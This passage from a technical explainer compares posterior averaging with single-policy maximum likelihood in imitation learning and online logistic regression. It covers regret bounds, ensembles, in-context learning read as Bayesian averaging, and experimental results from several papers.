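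For ten parameters and ten thousand recordings, the bounds on the excess log loss per recording are:

| | $B=5$ | $B=20$ | Cost as $n$ grows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One $\theta$, gradient steps (constants left out) | 0.05 | 0.20 | $n$ |
| One $\theta$, Newton steps (constants left out) | 1.4 | 4 million | $n$ |
| AIOLI | 0.038 | 0.16 | $n$ |
| Posterior average, uniform prior | 0.010 | 0.012 | $n^5$ or more |

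*Mixability made efficient* (Jézéquel, Gaillard and Rudi, 2021) replaces the posterior with a normal distribution, which is easy to sample. With $K$ possible actions, the total excess is then of order $dK(B^2+B\log n)$, compared with $dK\log(Bn)$ for the exact posterior, and the computation grows like $n^4$. *Efficient Methods for Online Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2021) gets a similar bound with much less computation, but its time per prediction still grows like $K^3$, which is more than $10^{14}$ for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

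Averaging also helps when maximum likelihood has no solution. If some $\theta$ classifies every recorded action correctly, doubling $\theta$ raises the likelihood, so no finite maximum exists. Gradient ascent keeps increasing the norm of $\theta$ in one direction, and its predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1. Di Gennaro and colleagues show that the posterior average instead gives each action a probability that approaches the share of directions fitting the recordings that predict it. For example, suppose the state has two features and the fitting directions span an arc of 60 degrees. If 40 of those degrees predict a left turn in a new state, the average turns left with probability 2/3.

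### Substitutes for neural networks

No one can compute the exact posterior of a large neural network. The usual substitute is an *ensemble*, which averages the predictions of several networks with equal weights, each trained by maximum likelihood from a different random start or on reordered data. By convexity, the ensemble's KL is at most the average KL of its members. But the progressive mixture's guarantee does not carry over, because it depends on giving every policy its prior weight before any data arrive, and an ensemble gives weight only to the networks that were trained.

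The earlier driver turns right at 1% of junctions. If a hundred recorded trips contain no right turn, every member of the ensemble is the always-left policy, so the ensemble has infinite KL whatever its size. *Bootstrapping*, which trains each member on a random resample of the recordings, doesn't help because no resample contains a right turn. If the prior weights are equal, the posterior still gives the driver's true policy a weight of 12%.

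Another substitute averages only the best policies that a search has found, keeping their exact relative weights. If these policies have a share $m$ of the full posterior weight, the truncated average is within $1-m$ of the full one in total variation. But the learner cannot calculate $m$ without searching the rest of the class. KL can again be infinite if only discarded policies give positive probability to something the expert does.

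Ensembles that mix action probabilities at every step also have the fog problem. Following one randomly chosen member for the whole episode avoids it without extra computation.

A learner can use the demonstrations to check any substitute for the exact posterior average, such as an ensemble. It trains the ensemble on growing portions of the data and adds up the log losses of each version on the trajectories that come next. The final predictor averages these versions, weighting each by the number of trajectories it predicted. In expectation, its KL divergence exceeds that of any fixed policy by at most the difference between the versions' total log loss and that policy's, divided by $n$. This follows from the last steps of the progressive-mixture proof, which work for any sequence of predictors. So although an ensemble has no useful bound in advance, the learner can get one afterwards from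 its sequential log loss.

### One network trained on many experts

Maximum likelihood can itself produce a posterior average. Suppose each training sequence contains several trips by one unnamed driver, and half of the sequences come from driver A and half from driver B. Driver A produced 62% of the sequences that begin with the trips left-left and left-right, so the next turn in these sequences is left with probability 0.69. A network that predicts this probability perfectly must output 0.69, which is the posterior average from the first section. The drivers' shares of the training sequences act as the prior.

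*What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves this for any sequences that share a hidden "concept" $z$, such as a topic or, here, a driver. For a network that has learned the training distribution perfectly, the average excess log loss over $t$ examples in the prompt is at most $\log(1/P(z))/t$, where $P(z)$ is the concept's share of the training sequences. The proof uses the same telescoping argument and applies to any architecture, because the result is a property of the training distribution.

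When such a network generates a trip, its own turns enter the context, so after one left turn the probability of another rises from 0.69 to 0.72. The network therefore produces the per-episode average without sampling from a posterior, and it has the same weakness as that average in the example with the prize and the frog.

Real networks learn the training distribution only approximately. To extend their bound to such networks, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues assume that every token has at least some fixed probability $c_0$ in every context, which excludes deterministic experts. They also assume that no prompt is more than $\kappa$ times as likely in use as in training. The bound then gains a term proportional to $\kappa$ times the pretraining error, and longer prompts do not reduce this term. If a concept makes up one in a million training sequences, $\log(1/P(z))$ is only 13.8, but $\kappa$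 can be as large as a million. The guarantee may therefore be weak for rare experts, even though exact averaging would identify them after a few examples.

For a linear model with normal noise, one variant of transformer attention computes the posterior mean exactly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues show that standard attention agrees with this variant, up to a constant factor, as the number of examples goes to infinity. In that limit the posterior has little uncertainty left to average over, so the result is weak evidence that standard attention performs this averaging in short prompts.

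### Experiments

Few imitation experiments directly compare a single policy with an average of policies, and the ones below measure task success or log loss on single actions. They do not measure KL over whole trajectories, where averaging has its largest proven advantage, or compare per-episode with per-step averages.

*Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to the textbook posterior. Its policies are logical combinations of small programs, with a prior that favours short programs. The learner keeps the 25 policies with the highest posterior probability and takes the action with the highest probability under their weighted average. On six grid games, the learner solved all test instances after at most five well-chosen demonstrations. Convolutional networks needed between 100 and 5,000 demonstrations to do the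 same on two of the games.

Most of that gap comes from the policy class and the prior. Silver and colleagues describe averaging as modestly better than using the single most probable policy. Replacing the prior with a uniform one, while still averaging, lowered success from 100% to 44% on one game and to 78% on another.

*Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) compares a single behaviour-cloning policy with ensembles of three and five on four control tasks. The single policy succeeded 44% of the time on a picking task and 68% on a pushing task. The ensemble of five policies, each trained on all the data in a different order, did best on every task. Ensembles that split the data among their members did not improve with size. Because the members of the best ensemble differed only in the order of their training data, the experiment is better evidence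 for averaging out the randomness of training than for weighting policies by the posterior.

For log loss, Di Gennaro and colleagues ran their sampler on the first 2,000 examples of three standard classification datasets. They used a small, constant number of sampling chains, which reduces the computation to order $n^2$. The posterior average did slightly better than AIOLI, and both had lower log loss than the gradient and Newton methods that keep one $\theta$. They did not test maximum likelihood refitted after every example, which is the most relevant alternative.

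Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, use the posterior to prepare a policy for later improvement by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning tries out the policy's own actions and makes those that earn reward more likely, so it cannot discover an action that has probability zero. In a small environment where each state has its own action probabilities, maximum likelihood copies the recorded frequencies, while the posterior average with a uniform prior adds one to every action's count before computing them. If a driver with four options turned left all six times at a junction, maximum likelihood turns left with probability 1 and the posterior average with probability 7/10.

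Following the posterior policy alone would lose too much reward when there are many actions, because it keeps trying other actions even where the expert is consistent. Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore mix a small share of it, at most one over the number of actions, into the maximum-likelihood policy. They prove that the mixture has the same rate of lost reward as maximum likelihood alone and gives each of the expert's actions a useful minimum probability. With uniform noise and the same reward guarantee, that minimum shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows.

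Their robot experiments use a rougher approximation. An ensemble trained on bootstrap resamples estimates how uncertain the expert's action is in each state. A diffusion model then learns from the recorded actions with Gaussian noise of that size added. The table shows success rates in percent on three simulated tasks when a value function, learned from 1,000 or 2,000 trial episodes, chose among several sampled actions at each step.

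| Trial episodes | Task | Plain cloning | Fixed noise | Posterior noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | Lift | 59.4 | 61.5 | 74.2 |
| 1,000 | Can | 70.3 | 77.9 | 75.0 |
| 1,000 | Square | 44.8 | 48.1 | 52.4 |
| 2,000 | Lift | 68.1 | 76.1 | 81.3 |
| 2,000 | Can | 76.9 | 82.4 | 84.5 |
| 2,000 | Square | 54.4 | 54.2 | 56.8 |

Posterior noise scores higher than plain cloning in every row, by 2 to 15 points. Comparison with noise of a fixed size is a fairer test of whether the posterior matters, and there posterior noise scores higher in five of six rows. With 2,000 episodes its lead is only 2 to 5 points, and the reported uncertainties of the two methods overlap on all three tasks.
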